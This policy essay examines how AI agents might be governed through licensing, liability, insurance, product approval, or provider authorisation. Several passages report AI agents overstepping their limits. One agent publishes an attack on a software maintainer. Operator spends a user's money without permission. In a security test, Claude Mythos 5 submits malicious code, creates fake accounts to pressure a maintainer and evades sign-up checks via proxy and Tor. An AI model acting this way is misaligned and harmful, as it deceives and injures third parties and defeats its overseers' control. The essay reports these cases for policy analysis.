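Moss and Fein accept that lawmakers knew property rights were an option, but they doubt that Congress rejected them out of self-interest. They read the record as showing that members of Congress feared a few owners would buy up the frequencies and control what the public heard. They think a property system would have been enough if radio had been scarce but politically unimportant. Jackson (2023), in *Dispelling Revisionist Myths Regarding Spectrum Property Rights in the 1920s*, goes further and calls it a myth that property rights and markets would have worked better than the 1927 Act. He argues that people who believe this misunderstand the constraints and incentives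 that decision-makers faced at the time.

The historical dispute over motives is hard to settle, because a legislator can both fear monopoly and enjoy influence. Coase's economic point has gained more acceptance. In 1993, as Hazlett notes in *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users*, Congress let the FCC auction licenses, though not those for radio and television stations.

Exclusive rights to radio frequencies suit a broadcaster or a phone company, which uses the same frequencies all day. Amateurs transmit only now and then, so a private frequency for each of them would sit idle most of the time. They share frequencies under common rules instead, as do users of Citizens Band radio, who don't need individual licenses. Scarcity is therefore a reason for some rule about use, but not necessarily for a license.

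### What AI agents use up

Agents mostly use up people's attention and the capacity of online services. An official who spends ten minutes on one response to a public consultation can't spend them on another. Shambaugh and other volunteers who maintain free software have limited time to review changes from strangers. Websites also have limited servers, and clinics have limited appointments.

Many of these things were protected from overuse because using them took effort. Writing to a planning office about a new road took an evening, so most people with a mild opinion didn't bother. With an agent, they can send a well-argued letter in the time it takes to ask for one. If one in a hundred of Muse's 10 million account holders had it write to a public office each week, those offices would receive 100,000 extra letters a week.

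Suppose an office can handle 100 submissions a day and receives 80. Fifty users then each let an agent send one more submission every day. The office now receives 130, so its backlog grows by 30 a day. After 30 working days it has 900 unread submissions, and a new one waits nine days.

Each of the fifty users accounts for less than one percent of what arrives. If one of them stops, the backlog still grows by 29 a day. The office had room for 20 more submissions, so the first 20 users would have done no harm by themselves, and nothing distinguishes them from the other 30. In general, if users send *n* extra submissions a day and *n* is more than 20, the backlog grows every day by

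80 + *n* − 100 = *n* − 20.

How much harm one user does therefore depends on how many others are doing the same thing, which she has no way of knowing.

A backlog also lasts longer than radio interference, which ends when the transmitter stops transmitting. If all fifty agents stopped after 30 days, the office would each day receive 80 new submissions, as before, and could clear only 20 old ones. It would need another 45 working days to catch up.

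An exam for users would do little about this, because all 50 may already be careful and everything their agents send may be accurate and relevant. If the exam happened to keep out 30 of them, the backlog would stop growing, but only until the remaining 20 began to send two submissions a day. A limit on volume would work better. The office has room for 20 extra submissions a day, or 100 in a five-day week, so each of the 50 users could send two a week. Setting this limit is Hazlett's first decision, defining how much use is possible without conflict, and it matters more here than choosing the users.

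The office could also use AI to handle more submissions, for example by grouping those that make the same point. This would help with form letters, but less where the law requires an official to consider each case, such as an appeal against a refused benefit.

### Who can keep agents out

The comparison with radio is weaker where the owner of a service can refuse an agent. The naval operators listening for the *Terry* could sometimes tune amateurs out, but usually they had to listen through the interference. A website can block agents, charge them, or require users to prove who they are. Like the owner of the land in Coase's example, it can decide who uses its property without waiting for the government to license anyone.

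Banks have begun to restrict outside AI agents. Albu (2026) reports in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* that Citigroup does not let these agents log in to customers' accounts or make transactions on its platforms. Customers can still let some approved services read limited account information. Bank of America is restricting agents while it works out who is liable for a payment that an AI authorizes, and it wants a person to approve money leaving an account. JPMorgan Chase has also announced a block. By late October, some of Canada's largest banks had barred outside agents from online banking, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Some Canadian banks blocking personal AI agents amid security concerns* (2026). UK banks moved to block them in November.

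These banks made a decision about agents in their own systems within weeks, while a license law would take years. They could also set finer limits than a license usually does, as Citigroup did by letting some services read data but not make payments.

However, a bank decides in its own interest. American lenders have told regulators that agents might move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more interest. That would benefit the customers but cost the banks money. A bank that blocks agents protects its customers from errors and theft, but it may also be protecting itself from competition. Hazlett's suspicion of the broadcasters who welcomed the 1927 Act applies here too, even though no government is involved.

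Many others can't protect themselves as a bank can. A public office that must hear from everyone can't refuse all submissions written with an agent, because some will come from people who struggle to write. A fee would deter people with little money, and an identity check would deter people with reason to stay anonymous, such as someone reporting an employer. Volunteers who run a small website may lack the time or skill to tell agents from people. Shambaugh had no control over the site where MJ Rathbun published its attack on him. Anyone with a public email address has a similar problem, because they have to read at least part of a message to know they don't want it.

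The case for public rules is strongest where people have to stay open to strangers, and a quota would help them more than an exam. But a quota of two submissions a week would do little if one user could run fifty agents under fifty names, so someone has to record who runs each agent. The government would also need a way to deal with people who repeatedly exceeded their quota. The 1912 Act is a model for both because it listed the stations and let the government revoke a license after repeated violations. It also worked with very little testing. An amateur who lived too far from an examiner could get a license just by applying.

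## Whether liability, insurance or product approval would be enough

A government can let people run agents without a license and make them pay for any harm that results. General law already makes users liable, at least in principle. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that the Trump administration has embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, though who would pay is unsettled.

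A lawsuit comes after the harm, but the prospect of one can make people careful beforehand. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, which a law journal published the following year, sets out four tests for whether liability works better than safety regulation, of which licensing is one kind:

- whether the people taking the risk know more about it than the government does
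- whether they could pay for all the harm they might cause
- whether they might escape a lawsuit
- what each system costs to run

Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, concluded that governments had broadly been right to leave ordinary accidents mainly to liability and to regulate serious hazards to health and the environment.

*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) compares the two main forms of liability. Under strict liability, people pay for any harm they cause. Under the negligence rule, which is much more common, they pay only if they took less care than a court thinks they should have.

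### Who knows more about the risk

An agent's user knows which accounts the agent can access, what she has told it to do, and often who would be harmed by a mistake, so she can choose precautions that suit her situation. No regulator could keep track of these details for millions of people.

She knows much less about how the agent will behave. In February 2025, OpenAI's experimental agent Operator spent $31.43 of *Washington Post* reporter Geoffrey Fowler's money on eggs without his permission. Fowler had logged Operator into his grocery account, which gave it access to his payment details. OpenAI's safeguard against unapproved purchases failed. Haykel (2025) recounts the case in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* and argues that developers can often prevent such harm more cheaply than users, because they control the agent's design, training data and safety measures.

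By this test, users should be liable for the access and instructions they give, and providers for faults in the agent. An exam would help only if the examiners knew something about running agents safely that users did not.

### Whether the user can pay

Liability deters people only if they have something to lose. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of a person with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. He will be no more careful than if the harm were $30,000, because that is the most he can lose. Such a person is called judgment-proof, meaning too poor to pay for the harm he causes.

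Suppose a user has $5,000, and her agent has a 1 percent chance of doing $200,000 of harm to other people this year, perhaps by corrupting a small company's records. The expected harm is 1 percent of $200,000, or $2,000. She could halve the chance by checking the agent's work, which would take $300 worth of her time. Under strict liability, the benefits of checking are:

- reduction in expected harm: (1% − 0.5%) × $200,000 = $1,000
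- reduction in what she expects to pay: (1% − 0.5%) × $5,000 = $25

The precaution is worth taking, since it costs $300 and prevents $1,000 of expected harm. But it saves the user only $25, so she skips it. It would pay for itself only if she had at least $60,000 to lose.

The negligence rule gives her a stronger reason to be careful. If a court would accept the checking as reasonable care, doing it frees her from liability. The checking then saves her 1 percent of what she owns instead of half a percent, so it pays for itself once she has $30,000. Shavell proves a general version of this result. But if she has only $5,000, checking saves her $50, so she still skips it. Courts can sometimes take part of a person's future wages, which gives her more to lose, but bankruptcy often limits this.

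Having little to lose also affects whether she runs the agent at all. Suppose the agent is worth $500 a year to her. Even with the precaution, running it costs $1,300 a year in her time and expected harm, so she ought not to run it. But if she skips the precaution, she expects to lose only $50, so she runs it.

One remedy Shavell considers is requiring people to own a minimum amount of assets before they take up a risky activity. But a $200,000 minimum would shut out many users who would gladly pay for the expected harm, which is only $1,000 with the precaution. He also considers extending liability to someone who has more money and some control over the person taking the risk, as the law does with employers. For an AI agent, the party held liable would usually be the provider, and Britain has chosen something similar for self-driving cars. This would not work for a model that a person downloads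 and runs on her own computer.

Criminal penalties can deter people who have no money, but it is unclear how they apply to AI agents. The US Justice Department has long prosecuted people who break into company networks, but Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks Raise Thorny Questions of Legal Accountability*, describes uncertainty over who is accountable when an AI breaks in on its own.

### Whether the user can escape a lawsuit

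A victim can't sue someone she can't find, and the operator of MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, is still anonymous.

In theory, courts can make up for this by raising damages. If victims hold only one in four injurers liable, courts could award four times the harm, and injurers would still pay the full amount on average. Shavell shows that if the harm is *h* and the probability of being held liable is *q*, damages should be *h*/*q*. Raising damages does not deter people who are judgment-proof, however. The user with $5,000 could not pay $200,000, so the prospect of owing $800,000 would not make her more careful.

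People also rarely sue over small harms. Usman's wasted trip to buy a keyboard cost him far less than a lawyer would. Shavell describes a case where a precaution would cost one hundredth of the harm it prevents, but nobody takes it because the harm is smaller than the cost of suing. Agents could cause a great deal of this kind of harm. A public office with a backlog of submissions would have nobody to sue, since no user has done anything unlawful.

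A victim who finds the user must still prove that the user caused the harm and, usually, was careless. Haykel warns that courts may struggle to divide responsibility among developers, deployers and users, and that there are no clear standards of reasonable care for developers.

Haykel also points to rules that reduce or bar compensation for victims who were partly at fault. In Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia, a victim who was even 1 percent at fault gets nothing. But these rules mainly affect users harmed by their own agents, as Fowler was after logging Operator into his account, because a third party like Usman has usually done nothing careless.

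### What each system costs to run

Licensing costs money for every applicant, not only when someone has been harmed, as liability does. If each license cost $50 to administer, licensing the 10 million people who signed up for Muse in its first weeks would cost $500 million, even if few of them ever hurt anyone.

Courts can also examine behavior more closely than regulators, because they deal only with the cases in which harm occurred, as Shavell (2012) argues. A judge could read every message between MJ Rathbun and its operator, but a licensing office could not do that for every user.

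Each lawsuit is expensive, however. Shavell cites estimates that the legal system spends a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives.

Together, the four tests favor liability for most personal agents. An agent that shops and books travel will seldom do more harm than its user can pay for, and the shop or hotel usually knows who she is. Liability is much weaker for agents that work on other people's servers, because the harm can far exceed what the user can pay for and she can more easily stay anonymous.

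Governments can combine these approaches. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, finds that using liability and regulation together is generally better than using either alone, because regulators know too little about the risk to set perfect rules, and some people who cause harm are never sued or can't pay.

### What compulsory insurance adds

Most US states require car owners to have liability insurance, which pays the people they injure. The same rule would change the choices of the user with $5,000. If we ignore the insurer's own costs, full coverage would cost her $2,000 a year, or $1,000 if she took the precaution.

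She would not buy this insurance voluntarily, because $195,000 of the $200,000 of cover is for harm she could never pay for, so 97.5 percent of her premium would protect other people. If the law makes her buy it and the insurer can see whether she checks the agent's work, she will spend $300 worth of time to save $1,000 on the premium. She then bears the full $1,300 cost of running the agent, and gives it up if it is worth only $500 to her. Shavell makes a similar point about parents, who may delay letting a teenager drive if they have to pay for the extra insurance.

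Compulsory insurance can make her less careful if the insurer can't see what she does. She pays $2,000 whether or not she checks the agent's work, and she no longer risks even her own $5,000. Shavell (2005) concludes in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* that insurance requirements tend to improve care when insurers can observe it and weaken it when they can't.

Car insurers rarely watch people drive, but they can charge more after a crash or a speeding conviction. They rely partly on state driving records for this, so licensing helps insurance work. Insurance can't replace the license, because a 13-year-old whose parents can afford the premium may still be unable to drive. Money also can't undo a death, and the minimum cover that states require is often far less than a serious injury costs. Some people drive illegally without insurance. States have responded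 by requiring drivers to insure themselves against uninsured motorists, or by setting up funds to pay the victims.

Insurers could monitor an agent's user more closely than they monitor a driver, since an agent can keep a record of everything it does. The record could show what access the user gave the agent and whether she read messages before approving them. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes Harbor, a San Francisco startup that has raised $10 million to monitor every agent a company runs, block bad decisions before they take effect, and insure the remaining risk. A private user might not want an insurer to watch her agent this closely, especially if it handles her email.

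### Whether insurers cover harm by agents

Insurers have begun to exclude AI from general business policies while selling separate cover for it. Until recently, the general policies paid for harm involving AI because they did not exclude it. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares this change to one about twenty years ago, when insurers excluded hacking from standard policies and created cyber insurance.

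In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts the standard forms that most US general liability insurers build on, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. ISO defines generative AI as a system trained on data that can create content or responses, including text, images and computer code. Agents built on language models fit this definition. The broadest exclusion applies to bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. A company whose policy has this exclusion might not be covered if its agent published an attack like the one on Shambaugh.

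By August, more insurers were asking state regulators to let them use the ISO exclusions, according to a lawyer quoted in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026). In November, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that AI exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and that most businesses had not checked theirs.

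Cyber insurers have mostly kept covering AI. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) found that they were generally clarifying their policies instead of adding exclusions. The insurer QBE, for example, still pays when AI leads to a conventional cyber incident. Coverage is less clear when an agent does damage with access its owner deliberately gave it, because there may be no hacker or break-in. Some insurers may decide that a costly decision by an agent working as designed is not a cyber event.

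A few insurers sell cover specifically for AI. In November 2026, Cowbell announced a policy for US businesses whose AI agents act on their behalf (*Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs*, Insurance Journal, 2026). Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL cover particular failures, such as false output from a model.

All of these policies are for businesses. A private user may have some liability cover through her home insurance, but this typically pays for injuries and damaged property, not for money that a stranger loses because of a misleading email. If a law now required every user to insure her agent, many might be unable to find an insurer willing to cover them.

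Insurers have good reason to hesitate to cover AI agents, because they have few past claims to base prices on and many claims could arrive at once. Car crashes mostly happen independently, but a bad update to one model could make thousands of agents fail on the same day. If the law required insurance, anyone insurers refused to cover could not legally run an agent, so insurers would in effect be issuing licenses.

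### Approving the machine instead of its user

A government can regulate a device and leave its users almost unregulated, as the US does with Citizens Band (CB) radio. The US once required individual CB licenses but dropped the requirement after huge numbers of people ignored it. Under current FCC rules, almost anyone of any age may use a CB radio without applying for permission. The radio must be FCC-certified, and the user may not raise its power or attach an amplifier. Users must also share the channels, give priority to emergencies, and stop for at least one minute after talking with another station for five minutes.

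CB radio combines product approval with license by rule. The government can still exclude individuals, because nobody may use a CB radio while under an FCC cease-and-desist order.

Product approval works for CB radios because the main hazard, interference with others, depends largely on the radio's power and frequencies, which a laboratory can measure. If one radio passes, others of the same design should be equally safe. A rude or incompetent user can still annoy people, but four watts usually isn't enough to bother anyone far away.

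Product approval can fail to protect others when someone changes the device. John Hays used an amplifier to raise his CB radio's power from the permitted four watts to 750. When FCC officials came to his door, he disconnected and destroyed the amplifier, but a few months later he was using another one at 75 watts. The FCC fined him $15,000 for operating without a license, reasoning that the automatic license for CB users covers only radios that meet the technical rules.

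CommLawBlog thought this unfair, because the FCC would never have given Hays a license for so much power. It argued that the FCC should have fined him for exceeding the power limit and using unauthorized equipment, which carry lower base fines of $4,000 and $5,000. Either way, the FCC had a clear limit and could measure how far Hays had exceeded it.

Some dangers of agents also come from the product itself, such as the leaks of private chats through Muse. A government could require tests for such faults before a company releases an agent. It could also test whether the agent reliably asks its user before spending money, which Operator failed to do. These tests would protect people from every copy of the agent, even when its user is careless.

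But an agent's reach depends heavily on which accounts its user connects. Connecting accounts is the normal way to use an agent, so she doesn't have to modify it as Hays modified his radio. A CB radio would pose the same problem if its maker included a socket for an amplifier and encouraged owners in the manual to plug one in.

Approval is also harder to keep up to date for agents. A provider can replace the model behind an agent overnight, whereas a CB radio stays the same after the laboratory tests it. Some agents have no single manufacturer. MJ Rathbun's operator wrote its instructions himself and switched between models from several companies, so approving each model would not have meant approving the agent.

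In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) are more optimistic about controlling agents through software. They point out that agents often act through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program send requests to another. The company that runs an API can decide which requests to accept, so a shop could refuse an absurdly large order even if the user had told the agent to place it. They also argue that developers can train models to refuse harmful tasks, and that agents should explain their actions so users can prevent or correct mistakes.

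These controls do little for people who, unlike a shop or a bank, can't screen out agents. An agent can also use a website through a browser, as a person would, instead of through an API made for programs. Training helps, but according to Claims Journal, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all disclosed that their agents escaped test environments and attacked real companies.

Product approval would work best for an agent with limits that its user can't remove, such as a cap on how many strangers it may contact in a day. Such an agent would be the closest equivalent to a four-watt radio. But someone who wants an agent to maintain software or run a business will need one without such limits, and the harm it can do will depend mostly on what she connects it to.

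## Who should hold the license when the machine does the acting

A driving examiner tests the person who will steer the car, but an agent's user sets a task, connects some accounts and may be asleep while the agent contacts strangers. A licensing exam could not test how well the user does the work, because the agent does it. The government might do better to license the company behind the agent. Regulators of aircraft, radio stations and cars have all had to decide who is responsible for a machine that runs with little human help, and they have reached different conclusions.

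### The pilot in command

An airliner flies on autopilot for most of its journey, but US aviation rules still make one person, the pilot in command, directly responsible for its operation and give her the final say over it. If the autopilot flies the plane into airspace it has no permission to enter, she is still responsible, because supervising the autopilot is part of her job.

This is fair to the pilot because she can do something about the danger. She is in the cockpit, she can switch the autopilot off, and she has shown an examiner that she can fly without it.

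An agent's user can also stop the agent, rewrite its instructions or disconnect its accounts. But she often isn't watching, and she may be unable to do the task herself. Someone who has an agent write software because she can't program won't notice a dangerous line of code, even if she reads every line. Treating her as a pilot in command would give victims someone to hold responsible but do little to help her prevent the harm. The role suits a user who understands the work and approves each important step, but an agent used that way doesn't have high autonomy.

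The FAA requires a certified remote pilot in command for small commercial drones, and someone must normally keep the drone in sight. For drones that fly out of sight, it proposed rules in August 2025 that would put most of the responsibility on the organization operating them rather than on an individual pilot.

### Radio stations that run unattended

US amateur-radio rules let some stations transmit unsupervised. A station's control operator, the licensed person responsible for its transmissions, must normally be at a control point from which she can run the station. The control point can be miles from the transmitter. Under automatic control, she doesn't have to be at the control point.

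FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 47. Telecommunication § 47.97.109 Station control* allows only certain kinds of station to run automatically. These include repeaters, which pick up a signal and resend it so that it reaches farther, and beacons, which transmit so that people can check how well signals are traveling. If an FCC regional director gives notice that a station is transmitting improperly or causing harmful interference, automatic operation must stop and can't resume until the director approves.

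The power to stop a station would have been useful against the AI agent MJ Rathbun, whose operator left it running for days after people objected to its attack on Scott Shambaugh. Under a rule like the one for radio, an official could have ordered the operator to shut the agent down, and he would have needed approval to restart it. The official would have needed to know who the operator was, but not to prove that he had been careless.

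Deciding which agents should be allowed to run unattended is harder. Repeaters and beacons each do one predictable thing, and under the rules, their equipment is supposed to keep them within the law while the operator is away. An agent that only tracks the price of a television is similarly predictable, but if an agent can write to anybody about anything, nobody can list in advance what it might do.

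Amateur-radio rules also excuse a repeater's control operator if the repeater inadvertently relays someone else's unlawful message, and hold the person who sent it accountable instead. This excuse does not suit agents that write their own messages. If MJ Rathbun wrote its attack without instructions, no other person sent it, so blaming the sender would have left nobody accountable.

### Self-driving cars in Britain

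The UK has the most detailed answer for a machine that makes its own decisions. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* moves responsibility from the person in the car to a company in stages, depending on how much of the driving the person still does.

The car must first pass the "self-driving test", which requires it to travel safely and legally while its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it, ready to step in. The government must judge safety against a published statement of principles, which must aim to make self-driving cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. An authorization covers only the places and circumstances it lists, so a car might be allowed to drive itself on motorways but not in towns.

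Each authorized car must also have an authorized self-driving entity, a company that is generally responsible for making sure the car continues to pass the test. This company may be the manufacturer or the software developer, and it must be reputable, financially sound and competent. A public register records which company is responsible for each authorization. The government can suspend an authorization while it investigates a suspected problem, and it can withdraw one without the company's consent after a single traffic infraction.

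Some cars will drive themselves for only part of a journey, and these need a "user-in-charge", a person in the car who can take over. While the car drives itself, she is immune from prosecution for how it drives. If it runs a red light, regulators can penalize the company, but she has committed no offense. She must still hold a driver's license, be fit to drive and stay awake in the driver's seat. She also remains responsible for other duties, such as insurance, parking and securing the load. Slaughter and May's *The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 becomes law in the UK* notes that her immunity has exceptions, for example if she uses the car while it is in a dangerous state.

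She needs the license because the car may signal her to take over driving, which the Act calls a transition demand. The car must make the demand in a way she can perceive, including if she has a disability, and give her enough time to prepare. It must drive safely in the meantime, alert her again when the time runs out, and handle the situation safely if she still doesn't respond.

Other cars will travel with nobody in charge, carrying only passengers or freight, or nothing at all. A licensed operator must oversee these journeys. Like the company behind the car, the operator must be reputable, financially sound and competent, and it is generally responsible for detecting and responding to problems on the way. Taylor Wessing's *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act* says the operator is expected to be the manufacturer in most cases. Passengers don't need a driver's license because they will never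 have to drive.

The Act shows how lawmakers divided the responsibility, but the division hasn't yet been tested in practice. The government can't authorize any car until both Houses of Parliament approve the statement of safety principles. The statement was still a draft in September 2026, when ITS UK, an industry association for transport technology, published its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles*. The operator licenses also depend on further regulations.

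Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief, applies the same reasoning to AI agents. It proposes that users bear most of the liability when they closely supervise an agent, and that developers bear more as the agent decides more for itself. It also suggests mandatory logs of what agents do, and insurance that pays victims quickly and then recovers the money from whoever could best have prevented the harm.

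The comparison works well for faults in the agent. If a user asks for a dinner reservation and the agent invents a medical emergency to get a table, the user is much like the passenger in a car that runs a red light. A company is also easier to regulate than its customers, because a regulator can stop every copy of a faulty agent with one suspension instead of withdrawing permission from millions of users one by one.

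It works less well for the user's own choices. A passenger chooses little more than a destination, and she can't tell an authorized car to tailgate someone. An agent's user chooses its task and access, and sometimes writes instructions that shape its behavior, as MJ Rathbun's operator did when he told it not to stand down. The Act leaves the user-in-charge responsible for the load because she controls it. With an agent, most of the danger can come from what the user controls.

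The rules on transition demands would be easier to apply to agents than to cars. A car on a motorway can't just stop when its user fails to respond, but an agent that needs approval to send an email can usually wait until morning. A government could require agents to treat silence as a refusal. That rule would only work if the agent recognizes that it should ask, so it would not have helped Matt Robb, who said he never allowed Muse to give buyers his address.

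### Permission for the company behind the agent

British regulators have so far put the duties on firms. The four that deal with digital services, covering competition, finance, data protection and communications, issued a joint statement on AI agents in October 2026. *Maximising Consumer Interests in AI*, published by their joint forum, the DRCF, gives the competition authority's position that existing consumer and competition law still applies and that businesses are responsible for what their agents say and do.

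In November, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) explained when a company behind a personal agent may need its authorization. Stan (2026) reports in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* that the question arises once an agent goes from giving information to acting, for example by moving money, arranging a loan or making investment decisions. A company can't avoid the requirement by calling itself a technology provider. Some products will need authorization at launch and others as they take on more functions. Banks remain fully responsible when they use another company's AI, and senior managers answer for the models in their area.

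The user's part is to give the agent its authority. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, an FCA review concluded that consumers must be able to give an agent limited authority that they can withdraw and others can verify. The review also calls for separate digital identities for the person and the agent, so that a bank can tell who is acting and for whom, but it didn't propose how to set these up. Britain has no definition of an agent's identity yet, and the review warns that companies may develop incompatible standards.

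A verifiable grant of authority would help in some of the same cases as a license. For example, a seller could check that an agent had permission to agree on a price. But the grant would show only that the user had agreed to what the agent was doing, not that she was competent to supervise it.

In the United States, Senator Mark Warner has drafted a bill, the AI AGENT Act, that would also regulate providers. He released the draft in June 2026 to collect comments before introducing it. *Warner Unveils Discussion Draft of Legislation to Create Innovative Market* (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, 2026) presents the act as a way to give consumers a choice of trustworthy agents.

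DLA Piper's *Senator Warner's discussion draft on securing AI agents* (2026) describes a proposal that would require agents and their providers to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) before acting for users on large online platforms, those with at least 50 million US customers or subscribers. In return, the platforms would have to give registered agents access on fair terms. An agent would have to record its actions as it took them, stay within the authority its user gave it, and not favor its provider at the user's expense. The FTC could remove agents and providers that broke the rules.

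The draft calls this a registry, but the FTC would evaluate agents and could exclude them, so it is closer to product approval combined with a license for companies. It would also protect users more than third parties. The duty of loyalty protects a user from an agent that steers her toward expensive products, but not a landlord from an agent that invents a reference for its user. However, the draft forbids providers from managing a user's dealings in ways that cause reasonably foreseeable harm, which might cover some cases like the landlord's.

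Neither the FCA's guidance nor Warner's draft addresses whether the user is fit to run an agent. Both let the user choose the task, although the provider may refuse it.

### How far users control their agents

The main argument for licensing users is that they make choices nobody else can make for them. According to Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty*, users may also decide how much an agent does without approval, depending on the agent. A provider can pass every official check without knowing that a user has given her agent the password to her employer's servers, or why she wants it to find a stranger's address.

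The argument is weaker if agents don't reliably do what users tell them. The best evidence on this comes from a July 2026 incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. AISI had asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a small network built for a security exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model had internet access, and the safeguards that normally limit hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs, it took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations.

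In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project, then created several fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI says no harm resulted. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a mistake in the test's instructions had ruled out the intended solution, which made the exercise very difficult or impossible to solve within the rules.

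The model had referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. If it had misunderstood, a user could have prevented the attack by telling it that the people were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the incident at AISI with simulated tools, so that nobody could be harmed.

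When the full record of a model's work on a long task no longer fits in its memory, the model relies on a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted its malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information. These stated or suggested that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise and that the model was on the real internet. The researchers then let the model continue for up to 50 turns. They also asked it separately whether an attack would be within the rules and whether it would harm anyone.

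With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. But it still attacked in every run the researchers observed, even with all 16 additions. When they then added a section to the summary with an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Telling the model who its target was made no difference, while explicitly forbidding the attack stopped it in 22 of 25 runs. A course for users could therefore teach them to write clear prohibitions instead of trusting an agent to draw the right conclusion from the facts. But users would have to think of the danger first, and few would think to forbid an agent to invent several people and use them to pressure a volunteer. A 12 percent failure rate is also high for such a plain order, although with only 25 runs the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 31 percent.

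The replay does not show that agents generally ignore their users. The researchers put the new information in the model's summary of its own work, but users usually give orders in their instructions, which a model might follow more closely. The model was also already about to attack. All of the scenarios were security exercises with safeguards off, which are very different from tasks like booking restaurants.

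Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 other simulated exercises to see how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 tried in 60 percent of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent. Two older models, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, tried in 8 and 7 percent. The other four tried in 1 percent or less, including the newer Opus 5.5, which never did.

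Every model was given the same exercises, so these differences came from the models, not from users. This favors regulating providers, who train the models and usually choose which one an agent runs on. But the size of the differences is uncertain. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89 percent of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, so it might act differently in a real exercise. Anthropic's newer models often suspected a test of their alignment, meaning whether they act as intended, and may have behaved better for that reason.

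The models also differed in why they held back. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not complete an attack, their reasoning mostly mentioned practical obstacles rather than harm or the rules. Facts about its target had not stopped Mythos 5, but in one run it gave up on the idea after it could not get an email account or create an account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

The best argument for giving users some responsibility is that they decide much of what an agent can reach. A user can't be sure that an agent will follow her instructions, but she can decline to give it her employer's password. But this control has limits. In the original incident, Mythos 5 started with little more than an internet connection and got past GitHub's sign-up checks by using a proxy service and the anonymity network Tor.

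The evidence therefore supports dividing responsibility as liability is divided, with providers answering for faults in the agent and users for the task they assign and the access they grant. A license for users would be useful only where an agent has enough access to do serious damage if it misbehaves, and it would have to focus more on how users limit that access than on how well they write instructions.

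### One user with many agents

A license usually covers one person doing one thing at a time. A pilot can command only one airplane at once, and the FAA doesn't let a remote pilot fly more than one small drone at a time without a waiver. But a user can start a hundred AI agents as easily as one, and each agent may start others.

A user can carefully supervise only a few agents. Suppose each agent asks for approval 15 times a day and a careful answer takes two minutes. One agent then takes half an hour of the user's day, and 20 agents take ten hours. Long before they had 20 agents, most people would start approving requests without reading them, or turn the requests off.

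The risk also grows with the number of agents. If each has a 1 percent chance of causing a serious incident in a year, and the incidents are independent, the chance that *n* agents cause at least one is

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

If each agent has a 1 percent chance of an incident and incidents are independent, the chance of at least one is about 18 percent for 20 agents and about 63 percent for 100. Incidents may not be independent, because a user will often give all her agents the same instructions, and one bad sentence in them could make every agent fail at once.

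A license that tests the user once would treat the owner of one agent and the owner of a hundred alike. Britain's planned license for operators of driverless cars is a better model, since it requires an operator to notice and respond when something goes wrong and to have sound finances, but not to watch every journey. For agents, similar conditions might include an alarm when one does something unusual, a way to stop them all at once, and insurance that rises with their number. A business could meet these conditions, but few private users could, so in practice the conditions would limit how many powerful agents a private person could run.

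Agents that hand work to other agents make it harder to say who is responsible. Interface warns that this can greatly increase the number of people connected to a single harm. If a user's agent hires another company's agent to find a plumber, and that agent harasses the plumber, the user may not know that the second agent exists. Warner's draft would forbid an agent to pass its authority to another entity unless the user had expressly agreed. A government could go further and treat every agent that a user's agent starts or hires as the user's own, much as amateur-radio rules hold a station's licensee responsible even when someone else is the control operator. That would be harsh on users who could not have foreseen the chain, but it would give them a reason to forbid their agents to delegate.

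### Agents without a provider

All the proposals that regulate companies assume there is a company to regulate, but people can also download an open model and run it with free agent software such as OpenClaw or Hermes Agent. In 2026, AISI found that two recent open models performed about as well on hacking tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier.

Nobody in this case corresponds to the authorized self-driving entity. The model's developer doesn't know who has downloaded it and can't recall the copies. The agent software may come from volunteers who have never met the user. If she rents computing power, the provider could check her identity or cut her off, but it may know nothing about the task. If she uses her own computer, she is the only one left to license.

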